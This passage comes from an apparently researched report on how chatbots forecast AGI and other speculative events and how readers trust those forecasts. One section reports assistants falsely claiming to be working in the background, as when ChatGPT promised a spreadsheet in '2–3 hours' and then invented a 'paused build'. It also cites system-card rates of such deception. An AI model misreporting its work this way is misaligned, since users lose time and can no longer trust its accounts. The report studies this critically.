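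The prompt also supplied a base rate of 1% without explaining it. Ten models described their method as Bayesian, which means starting from a base rate and adjusting it for evidence. Going from 1% to 3% requires evidence about three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, and reaching 47.6% requires evidence 90 times as likely. These models had the same starting point, so their forecasts depended almost entirely on how strong they assumed the evidence to be. The paper gives the top forecast as 47.62% in one place, but the decimals are false precision, because the forecast would be 44.7% if the evidence were 80 times as likely instead of 90.

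Davide and colleagues describe the median as close to the result of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave a 10% chance by 2027. The survey used a different date and definition, and Davide and colleagues later concede that the comparison isn't a proper test of the models. The models also graded each other's forecasts on criteria such as whether the statistical model was complex enough. The forecast with the highest probability got the best grades, which shows only that other models found it well argued. The paper reports one forecast per model, so it doesn't show how much each model's forecast would vary if repeated.

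### When the options change

Opper, an AI company, publishes polls in which several models answer the same multiple-choice question and explain their votes. Three of these polls, *When will AGI be achieved?*, *When will we have an agi?* and *When will be the earliest time for AGI?*, had different sets of dates as answer choices.

| Question | Timeframes offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI be achieved? | Within 10, 50, 100 or 1,000 years | All six models chose "within 50 years" |
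| When will we have an AGI? | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Four of five chose "2040" and one chose "2030" |
| When will be the earliest time for AGI? | 2026, 2027, 2028, 2028–2035 or 2035–2040 | All six chose "2028–2035" |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the majority answer in all three polls. Their answers were that AGI might be possible as early as 2028 to 2035, that it is most likely around 2040, and that it is almost certain within 50 years. These answers are compatible, but a user who saw only one would get a very different idea of when to expect AGI depending on which one it was.

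Grok 4.1 Fast's answers are harder to reconcile. In the poll about spans of years, it called ten years (until about 2036) "overly aggressive". But when the options were 2030, 2040 and 2050, it voted for 2030 as "the most accurate timeline".

The spans of years were also nested, so anything that happens within 50 years also happens within 1,000. That made "within 1,000 years" the safest answer, but several models rejected the longer spans as too conservative. They may have treated these spans as later dates, or chosen a more informative answer over a safer one, as most of Yaniv and Foster's volunteers did.

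These polls are illustrations, not an experiment, because the questions changed along with the options and each page reports a single run. In two of the polls, the models read each other's arguments before the final vote, and both times Gemini switched to the majority's answer.

An open question leaves the precision of the answer up to the model. When Opper asked one, DeepSeek V3 answered "AGI by 2040 (±5 years)", a ten-year window with no stated confidence. In the 2023 survey, the date with a 10% chance (2027) and the date with a 50% chance (2047) were 20 years apart. Some of that gap reflects disagreement among the researchers, but DeepSeek's answer included no evidence to justify a window half as wide.

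### Irrelevant names and numbers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of wording by asking six models for the probability that language models would lead to AGI by about 2035. Each prompt quoted a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and some versions of the post tagged an AI company. The question covered AGI from any company, so the tag should have made no difference. Each model answered every version 1,000 times.

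Claude Opus 4.7's average probability was 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its developer, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google. The two GPT models showed no consistent shift. The models' reasoning mostly didn't mention any bias, so a user would usually have had no warning.

Gemini's average combines a drop of 9.7 points in a casually worded version with a rise of 0.4 in a formal one. The wording may not be the only reason for the difference, because the versions also quoted different posts. Paleka and colleagues include a check for this kind of instability, in which a model should give the same probability for two phrasings of the same question.

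A number in the prompt can also pull an estimate towards itself, which is called anchoring. Betley and colleagues found signs of strong anchoring on puzzles such as estimating the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a threshold and said that an estimate on one side of it would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates when the threshold was high. Part of this difference may come from the model favouring estimates that would send the money, so the test doesn't isolate anchoring.

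Predictions about speculative events may be especially susceptible to anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. A model with little evidence about when AGI will arrive should have low confidence, so a year in the user's question might have a large effect on its prediction.

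Some related evidence comes from studies in which models chose from lists of options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of four options affected every model's answers to opinion questions, though most of the models were small. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models simulated people answering a survey about which period mattered most when they planned their saving and spending. The simulated answers barely distinguished between nearby periods. Even when the models were given other survey answers, they chose "next few years" too often and "next year" too rarely.

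None of these experiments varied the dates mentioned in a question about AGI. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a two-step design that researchers could adapt. In some conversations, they could ask a model whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, and in others, before or after 2060. They could then ask for the model's own estimate. People would be a useful comparison, because wording affects their answers too. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about AI automating tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

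### Dates borrowed from human forecasts

Several models in Opper's polls justified their votes with human forecasts, which have changed a great deal. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The review also describes a "moving horizon", in which people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever asked, although the data are limited. A model that had learned this habit would keep giving the same number of years until AGI when researchers changed the date in its system prompt.

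Models can also misreport the forecasts they cite. In Opper's poll about the earliest date, GLM 5 wrote that expert surveys, including "Grace 2022", "consistently cluster around 2029-2032 medians". "Grace 2022" is presumably the 2022 survey that Grace co-authored, whose median was 2060.

Quoting a survey correctly doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent predictions about AI with what happened and found that most were too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so a chatbot that had repeated the survey's date would have been decades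 too late.

### Does the stated doubt match the spread of answers?

Suppose a model is asked many times when AGI will arrive, and it answers "2030" half the time and "2040" the other half. If it writes "AGI will arrive in 2040" without a hedge, the reader can't tell that it was equally likely to answer 2030. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this problem as the gap between how decisively an answer is worded and how confident the model is internally. The measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. They found that models conveyed their uncertainty poorly on questions of fact.

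*MetaFaith* (2025) later tested a broader range of models and found that how decisively they answered still didn't match their internal uncertainty well, although better prompts helped. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that even strong models often leave out hedges or use hedges that don't reflect how much their answers vary.

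A model might do better if it could describe the whole spread of dates it might give. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could state a distribution given in the prompt, but describing its own distribution is harder. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they would give to a question. They generally couldn't unaided, but their summaries improved when they first saw a sample of their own answers. For AGI, a program could ask for an arrival date 20 times in separate conversations, then show the model those dates and have it summarise them.

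Comparing a model's wording with the spread of its repeated answers would fail if the model gave the same date every time. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that post-trained models often settle on one answer, and a model that always gives "2040" would look certain on any measure based on repetition. Yona and colleagues' measure would then rate an unhedged "2040" as appropriate, even if the model had no evidence for it. A match between wording and spread shows that the wording reflects how much the model's answers vary, but that variation may be far too small.

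Another check avoids this problem by asking about several options, only one of which can be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four answers to a question, which should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when the same answers appeared as the user's. Someone could ask a model separately how confident it is that AGI will arrive by 2035, between 2036 and 2050, after 2050, or never. If the total is well over 100%, the model is overconfident about at least one of those options.

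### What "likely" means

Many chatbots express doubt in words instead of percentages. Wilkinson (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, a trade report about customer-service chatbots, quotes the researcher Mayank Kejriwal as saying that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance, while readers usually take it to mean about 65%. On these figures, readers would be less confident than the model, which doesn't support Wilkinson's warning that the mismatch may lead chatbots to overpromise. If the model was overconfident and its 80% forecasts came true 65% of the time, readers would end up with the right probability.

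The research behind the report is older than the models most people now use. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on the meaning of some probability words but not others.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to give higher numbers. The models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 and people's to 85, an average difference of about five points per word, which is much smaller than the 15-point gap in the trade report. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%, so "AGI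 is possible by 2035" is a particularly unclear forecast.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate request, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's result was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Llama3-8B, a small model, was off by 27.7, slightly worse than answering 50 every time. The best models therefore lose only a little information when they put a deadline probability into words.

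However, a model may define a word sensibly and still use it badly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimated that GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right 71% of the time when they contained "I think" but only 36% of the time when they contained "very likely". These figures are rough because some phrases may have been rare, but a reader who took "very likely" in its usual sense would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of those answers.

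Words for time such as "soon" are vague in a different way, because they don't specify how far away an event is. *TRAVELER* (2025), a test of how models reason about time, draws on a survey in which English speakers rated how well words such as "recently" described events from different lengths of time ago. The survey covered past events, so it doesn't show what "soon" means in a forecast. Researchers could use the same method to ask people and models whether "soon" fits an event one, five or twenty years away. Wilkinson advises companies to replace "soon" with a specific window, but that helps only if the chatbot has evidence for the window.

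### Qualifiers lost in summaries

A chatbot may leave out doubt that its source expresses. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients", putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

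DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For a set of medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with summaries by human experts. Claude models overgeneralised least. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest in the study date from early 2025.

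Asking models for accuracy often led to more broad conclusions in their summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. With a simple prompt, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, compared with 87 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

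The study covered research findings, not forecasts, but the same changes could easily add false temporal precision to a prediction. For example, "in 2023, surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047" could become "experts expect AGI by 2047". The shorter version omits the survey's date and the 50% chance the researchers gave to AGI arriving later or never.

### Timeframes nobody asked for

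None of the studies described here measured how often models give a timeframe without being asked. Davide and colleagues, Betley and colleagues, and Opper all asked models for a date or a probability, so their results don't show what models do when a user doesn't mention time.

An experiment could use 300 prompts that ask about speculative technologies but not about when anything will happen, such as "How would a pill that slows ageing work?" Raters would record whether each reply contains a future timeframe, how wide it is, and whether it comes with a hedge or a source. If a model gave a timeframe in about 20% of its replies, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Repeating each prompt in new conversations would show whether the timeframe stays the same.

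The experiment would also need prompts about scheduled events, such as eclipses, for which an unrequested date is helpful. Prompts about made-up technologies would test whether a model gives timelines out of habit. No one has written timelines for a made-up drug, so a model that predicts "three to five years" for one as readily as for the ageing pill is probably repeating a stock phrase.

In new conversations, the researchers could also ask the model for the probability that the event happens by the start and by the end of each time window it gave without being asked for one, to check whether those probabilities support the window.

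## Invented delivery times in deployed assistants

In several reported cases, an assistant promised to deliver work by a certain time when it had no means of doing the work. Users can check such a promise by waiting until that time, which isn't yet possible with a chatbot's predicted date for AGI.

### A spreadsheet in two to three hours

In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, the site's senior AI editor describes giving ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables in 2026 to turn into a spreadsheet. The tables had about 250 entries listing early Brazilian jiu-jitsu black belts in the UK. ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could extract the text but strongly recommended doing the job itself, and said its next message would contain a download link.

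After an hour with no message, the editor asked how much longer the job would take, and ChatGPT answered "About 2–3 hours". He checked the next day and found that nothing had happened. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't keep working once a reply had ended. It also falsely claimed that his question about the time had "paused the build", although no build had been running. He eventually had ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time and uploaded the resulting files to Google Sheets himself.

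ChatGPT couldn't work between messages, so the spreadsheet had no chance of arriving while the editor waited, however long the deadline. A wider range than "about 2–3 hours", such as "between two hours and two weeks", would have been just as wrong. The probability of "never" was 100%, compared with the 40% allowed in the ageing-pill example.

Two to three hours is a plausible estimate for a person, though, since typing up 250 entries in that time means spending about 30 to 45 seconds on each. This fits the idea that models copy human timelines, although a single case can't confirm it.

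### Other users' reports

In *Exposing Copilot’s False Time Estimates*, a June 2025 thread on Microsoft's user forum, a user complains that Copilot frequently answered "10–15 minutes" or "20–30 minutes" when asked when it would finish. The user concludes that Copilot was doing no work in the background and was repeating common phrases from its training text. A reply describes the problem as common to language models, but neither post includes a test.

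In *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes asking ChatGPT for a study course. ChatGPT said it needed another 30 to 45 seconds. Three hours later it still said "under a minute", and after two days it had produced very little.

An estimate that never gets shorter can be correct. If an event has the same chance of happening in every second until it occurs, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long one has already waited. But if the median wait were 45 seconds, the chance of still waiting after three hours would be one half to the power of 240, which is practically zero. By then, ChatGPT's own estimate was strong evidence that no work was under way.

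Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes a related failure in ChatGPT's voice mode. When asked to start a ten-minute timer, ChatGPT replied with what the writer calls "unearned confidence" that it had started one and would say when the time was up. ChatGPT falsely claimed that it could time ten minutes, but it didn't invent the duration, which the user had chosen. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Gizmodo that a fix would take a year.

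### How often assistants claim to be working

People are more likely to post about a broken promise than about an assistant that finished its work, so these reports can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), a safety document released with GPT-5.2, listed "claiming to do work in the background when no work was occurring" as one kind of deception found in the company's models. It put the overall rate of deception at 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but those rates also cover fabricated citations, false reports about tools and several other faults.

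In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured false claims of background work separately. They had a GPT-5 model grade the last reply in roughly 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It flagged such claims in about 32 of the GPT-5.2 replies (16.0 per 100,000) and 58 of the GPT-5.4 replies (8.3 per 100,000). The rate probably did fall, but these counts are too small to show precisely by how much.

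These rates may greatly understate the risk for someone who asks for a long piece of work, because most messages to a chatbot need only a short answer. If one message in a thousand asked for a job too long for a single reply, and GPT-5.4 made false claims only in response to those messages, about 8% of its replies to them would have contained one. Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with file attachments, so their sample would probably have missed the TechRadar case.

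The category doesn't require a time estimate either, so "I'm working on it" counts on its own. A poor estimate for real work doesn't count, but it might come under another category, presenting uncertain information as certain, which the grader found in 246.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. That category covers every subject, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the cases involved time.

Another OpenAI test may help explain why assistants so often answer "how much longer?" with a number. The company removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether models answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time when the format was flexible and 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict requirements, such as giving only a whole number. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time either way. A question about time also calls for a number, so some models may supply one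 as part of following the instruction.

### ChatGPT's rule against promising later work

Developers can use the system prompt to try to stop assistants from inventing delivery times. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic is the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Evidence about ChatGPT's prompt therefore comes from copies that users have extracted, which may contain errors or apply to only some versions.

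One such copy, *GPT-5 Thinking*, is dated 23 August 2025. It describes the model as unable to work in the background and forbids it to tell users to wait or to estimate "how long your future work will take". The prompt requires the model to do the task in its current reply. A copy of the later *GPT-5.2 Thinking* prompt contains the same ban.

If these copies are accurate, the rule didn't eliminate the problem, because Williams and colleagues found false claims of background work in GPT-5.2 conversations from December 2025 and January 2026. The rule may still have prevented many more such claims. The TechRadar case is even harder to interpret, because the article doesn't identify the model.

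Williams and colleagues' method could test the rule properly. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Researchers could do this twice for the same conversations, once with the rule and once without it. At a rate of 16 in 100,000, they would need several hundred thousand conversations to reliably detect the rate falling by half, but far fewer if they chose conversations where users asked for long jobs.

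### "This will take 2-3 weeks"

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can do long tasks, so its time estimates may refer to work it can actually do. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) notes that Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but that parts of it are visible while the program runs. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps, and those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 contain no rule about time estimates.

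A user captured the Claude Code prompt on 9 December 2025 and published it as *Claude Code System Prompt*. The section "Planning without timelines" tells the model to list concrete steps without time estimates, never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", and to let users decide the schedule.

A rule against that phrase suggests that Claude Code had been giving estimates of weeks. The rule doesn't show how long the work took, and two or three weeks might have been a fair estimate for a human team. The best evidence that coding agents overestimate their own working time remains the timed runs in *AgentTime*.

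A copy of version 2.1.50, from 20 February 2026, reproduced on the page *Claude Code*, has a broader rule. The model must never predict how long tasks will take, whether for its own work or for users' projects. The forbidden phrases now include "should be done in about 5 minutes" and "this is a quick fix". The second contains no number, so the rule covers vague statements about time as well as overly precise ones. The model must also omit time estimates when it offers a choice of plans.

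Another copy, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has the milder instruction to "avoid giving time estimates or predictions". The copy is undated but lists Opus 4.6 as the newest Opus model. Willison dates that model's release to 5 February 2026 and its successor's to 16 April, so the copy probably comes from that period. It may be slightly older or newer than the February copy with the strict wording.

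The rule may have disappeared soon afterwards. Piebald, a developer of programming tools, extracts the parts of Claude Code's prompt from the program and lists them. Its list for 17 April 2026 has no entry about time estimates, but that list was incomplete, and Piebald expanded it from 350 entries to 515 in June. The rule could have been in one of the missing parts or under a heading that didn't mention time.

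In July, Anthropic made a much larger change, removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company had found that strict rules gave the wrong result in some cases and that newer models could rely on their own judgement. The article uses a rule about code comments as its example and doesn't mention time estimates.

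The rule may therefore no longer apply to Anthropic's newest models, but there is no official confirmation that it was ever in the prompt or that Anthropic removed it. Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding tests after the cuts, but tests of whether code works wouldn't show whether the model had gone back to telling users their code would be ready in two to three weeks. The copies for ChatGPT cover only GPT-5 models, so they don't show whether OpenAI kept its ban for GPT-6.

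### What a planner loses

Users lose almost nothing under the ChatGPT rule, as it appears in these copies, because an estimate of when an assistant will finish can't be useful if it can't work after its reply ends. The user needs to know that the work won't continue. If ChatGPT had told TechRadar's editor this, he could have started transcribing page by page a day earlier.

The case for banning time estimates is weaker when an agent is actually doing the work. If Fable 5.1's errors in *AgentTime* follow the bell curve assumed earlier, a task it expects to take 15 minutes has only about a 7% chance of taking more than an hour. A ban would withhold estimates that are accurate enough to help someone decide whether to wait for the result or start something else.

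Withholding an estimate also leaves people to make their own, which are often too short, as Buehler and colleagues found in their study of thesis students. A person who gets no estimate from Claude Code may write "one week" in the project plan. But a model's estimate isn't necessarily better, especially if the model has no information about the team or its other work.

Records of past work would give a better estimate. Suppose a company wants to move a customer database to a new system before a release in three weeks. Its nine earlier moves of this kind took between four days and six weeks, and two took longer than three weeks. If the new move is like the earlier ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the ten. It therefore has a 20% chance of being the shortest or the longest, and an 80% chance of taking between four days and six weeks.

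The same reasoning puts the probability of missing the release between 20% and 30%. The new job has a 20% chance of taking longer than at least eight of the earlier ones, which would make it late, and a 10% chance of taking longer than exactly seven, in which case it might or might not be late.

An assistant could reply that the job will probably take between four days and six weeks, based on nine earlier moves, with a 20% to 30% chance of missing the release. This range is much wider than "2-3 weeks", but the estimate gives the company a reason to prepare a fallback. The company can check the nine records to see whether the new job resembles the earlier ones. It probably doesn't if people did the earlier moves by hand and an agent will do this one.

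The basis for the estimate also has to be real. A model that can invent "2–3 hours" can also invent "based on similar projects", and Pradhan and Goley's experiments suggest that describing sound methods makes a claim more persuasive, at least to other models. Models' ranges tend to be too narrow even when they are asked for high confidence, so asking for a wider range isn't enough. It would be safer for the software around the model to look up earlier durations and calculate the range from them, taking unfinished jobs into account. The same software could check whether a task is running before the assistant tells anyone to wait.

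Developers could then replace a general ban with an instruction to give a time only when records support it, and to show those records. That would rule out "this will take 2-3 weeks" when the figure is a guess, but still allow an estimate based on the nine earlier moves.

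## Do people believe the timeframes they are given?

An invented delivery time matters only if somebody relies on it, as TechRadar's editor did when he left ChatGPT to work until the next day. None of the studies described here tested whether people believe an AI's forecasts by giving one group a chatbot's forecast that the ageing pill will arrive "in three to five years" and another group a forecast of "within twenty years", then asking both how much they trust it. The closest studies varied the wording of time estimates from companies and delivery apps, or measured trust in AI answers to other kinds of question. Applying their results to a chatbot's dates means assuming that people read a chatbot's words much as they read a company's, and that trust in its other answers extends to its forecasts.

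### "52 weeks" or "1 year"

In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) gave 90 marketing students an announcement that a construction project was expected to take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The gap between those dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". In a similar experiment with 267 people, the gap for a car repair was about 25 days when the estimate was "1 month" and about 21 when it was "30 days".

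Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as their knowledge supports and no more. Listeners therefore presume that someone who says "52 weeks" has counted the weeks. If people apply the same assumption to a chatbot, its forecast will seem better founded when it uses a small unit, even if the unit is arbitrary.

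The effect of the unit disappeared when people doubted the source. Zhang and Schwarz had 128 people read that a carmaker would release a new kind of car in "2 years" or "104 weeks", then asked how long any delay would be. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, people expected a delay of 17.6 months after reading "2 years" and 9.6 months after reading "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, they expected 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, where a power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours", the unit changed people's expectations only if they had read that the company was trustworthy.

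So the time unit in a chatbot's forecast should matter much more to people who think the chatbot is knowledgeable than to people who see it as something like the fan website.

Choosing a coarser unit wouldn't correct false precision by itself, though. If an event has a constant risk of happening and a median wait of one year, the central 80% range runs from about eight weeks to 3.3 years. The students' 140-day window may have been reasonable for a building project with a schedule, but it would be far too narrow for that event.

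In *When 'year' feels near*, Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu combined data from whiskey auctions with seven experiments and found that a period seems longer when people read its length, such as "10 years", than when they read a calendar year. If this also applies to forecasts, the ageing pill would seem closer in a reply that gives "2036" than in one that gives "ten years from now".

### Precise numbers as a sign of knowledge

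Precise numbers can also make people prefer one adviser to another. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments by Oppenheimer, Angulo and Jerez-Fernandez. In the first, participants judged other people's answers to questions about quantities such as distances. People who had answered "2,611 miles" seemed more confident to them than people who had answered "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people played a price-guessing game in which audience members suggested figures such as "$60" or "$63". When the players chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds, they preferred people who had given more precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* connects this to online communication, where readers can't see a shrug or a hesitant look. People reading a chatbot's reply don't have these cues either.

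Some evidence suggests that precision works this way for AI as well. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim et al., 2021) reports five studies in which precise information from an AI system led to better evaluations and made people more willing to act on it, partly because they trusted it more. The studies concerned marketing, not predicted dates, and the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was.

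But people don't always trust precision. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research on what he calls the preciseness paradox. He asked people which of two statements was more believable, and they chose a precise estimate over a wider one that contained it, but people asked which statement they would be more sceptical about also chose the precise one. Teigen writes that the choice depends on how the question is asked and on how predictable people think the subject is. Most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting. Studies by Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted weather and climate forecasts more when they gave a range than when they gave a single value.

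On this evidence, a forecast that AGI will arrive on 14 May 2031 would probably make many readers suspicious, while "around 2031" might not. The ageing pill is a harder case because readers may expect precise answers about a medicine, even when it depends on research that may never succeed.

### Ranges that people accept

A typical chatbot reply such as "three to five years" is a range, and people often like ranges. In *How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?*, Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst (2025) report eight experiments with more than 5,300 participants on time estimates for services such as food delivery and satellite navigation. Of all the studies, these come closest to testing a computer's timing forecasts.

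Chicago Booth's *Late Deliveries Annoy Customers . . . but Don't Have To* describes the delivery experiments, in which an app estimated that a meal would arrive in 45 minutes, 40–50 minutes, 35–55 minutes or 15–75 minutes. Participants then saw 20 actual arrival times and rated the app, including how much they trusted its estimates. They nearly always preferred the narrow and moderate ranges to the single time, but they disliked the widest range. Participants in another study also preferred "35–55 minutes" to the more cautious single estimate of "55 minutes".

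People's dislike of the 15–75 minute range is another example of the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and it creates a problem for an honest forecaster. The upper end of that range is five times its lower end. In the 20% example, the correct 80% range is 0.5 to 10.3 years, so the upper end is about 20 times the lower end. "Three to five years" looks more like the ranges people preferred.

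A wide range may damage trust less if the reader understands why it is wide. Teigen notes that a wide range can indicate good knowledge when the quantity varies, such as the price of a plane ticket, but suggests ignorance when the quantity is fixed, such as the distance to the destination. A chatbot could therefore explain that the kind of event it is predicting happens at irregular intervals, if it has evidence that this is so.

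People also read more into the ends of a range than a forecaster may intend. According to Teigen, they usually consider a forecast correct if the outcome falls inside the range and wrong if it falls outside, whatever confidence the forecaster attached. They often think all the values inside are equally likely, and less numerate people tend to associate narrow ranges with high probabilities. A reader who sees "three to five years" may therefore treat year five as a deadline, although in the 20% example a third of events happen after that.

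### Doubt that persuades

Developers may worry that a chatbot will lose users' trust if it admits uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* tested this concern in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who described one event as "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* adds that people did dislike a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

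If the same holds for chatbots, "I'm not sure, but perhaps three to five years" would reduce trust somewhat, while "a 40% chance by the end of year five" would not. Impersonal wording may also help. Teigen describes a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". The same seems to apply to certainty, judging by *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024).

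Ranges can make people more likely to follow advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw those of a statistical model or a human adviser. At least half of the participants in each study also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In most of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit for a possible cash bonus.

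| What people predicted | Chose the advice when they saw only a best guess | Chose the advice when they also saw an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored by a basketball team | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| Hits in a baseball game, with random advice | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Total points in a football game | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's survey answers, with a 95% interval | 34.8% | 40.8% |

The difference averaged about three percentage points in the sports studies, and one study showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. If each person judged only one forecast, an experiment would need roughly 4,000 people per group to reliably detect a difference this small.

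The result in the baseball row is worrying because the adviser's predictions were random, yet adding an interval still made them more persuasive. The interval's width also made little difference in the survey study, where people were as likely to follow advice with a 75% interval as with a 95% one. The persuasive effect of an interval therefore doesn't seem to depend on how reliable the forecast is. A model whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time might gain as much trust from them as a calibrated one.

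### How much people trust AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, reports that people generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Steyvers calls the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows the calibration gap. A second measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A user who does this well would trust a model's date for the next eclipse and doubt its date for the ageing pill, but that is hard if the model states both in the same tone.

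Explanations can make it even harder to tell whether a timeframe is reliable. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust as the share of answers users judged correct that were wrong. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was especially high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave arguments for and against the answer. A paragraph about promising clinical trials could similarly make "three to five years" more convincing without making it more accurate, unless the chatbot also mentions trials that failed.

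Sources can have the same effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or made up. Trust usually falls once users check the references, but they rarely do so systematically.

The best evidence on whether experience corrects misplaced trust comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to always argue for the correct answer with some participants and always for the incorrect answer with others.

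When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start rather than building gradually, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

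These results probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot would be, because users don't normally face an assistant told to argue for one side. The researchers also chose questions that people found difficult. In a preliminary test, 90 students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. But few people know much about when an ageing pill will arrive either, and nobody can give them the right answer after the conversation.

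### Do users discount a chatbot's predictions?

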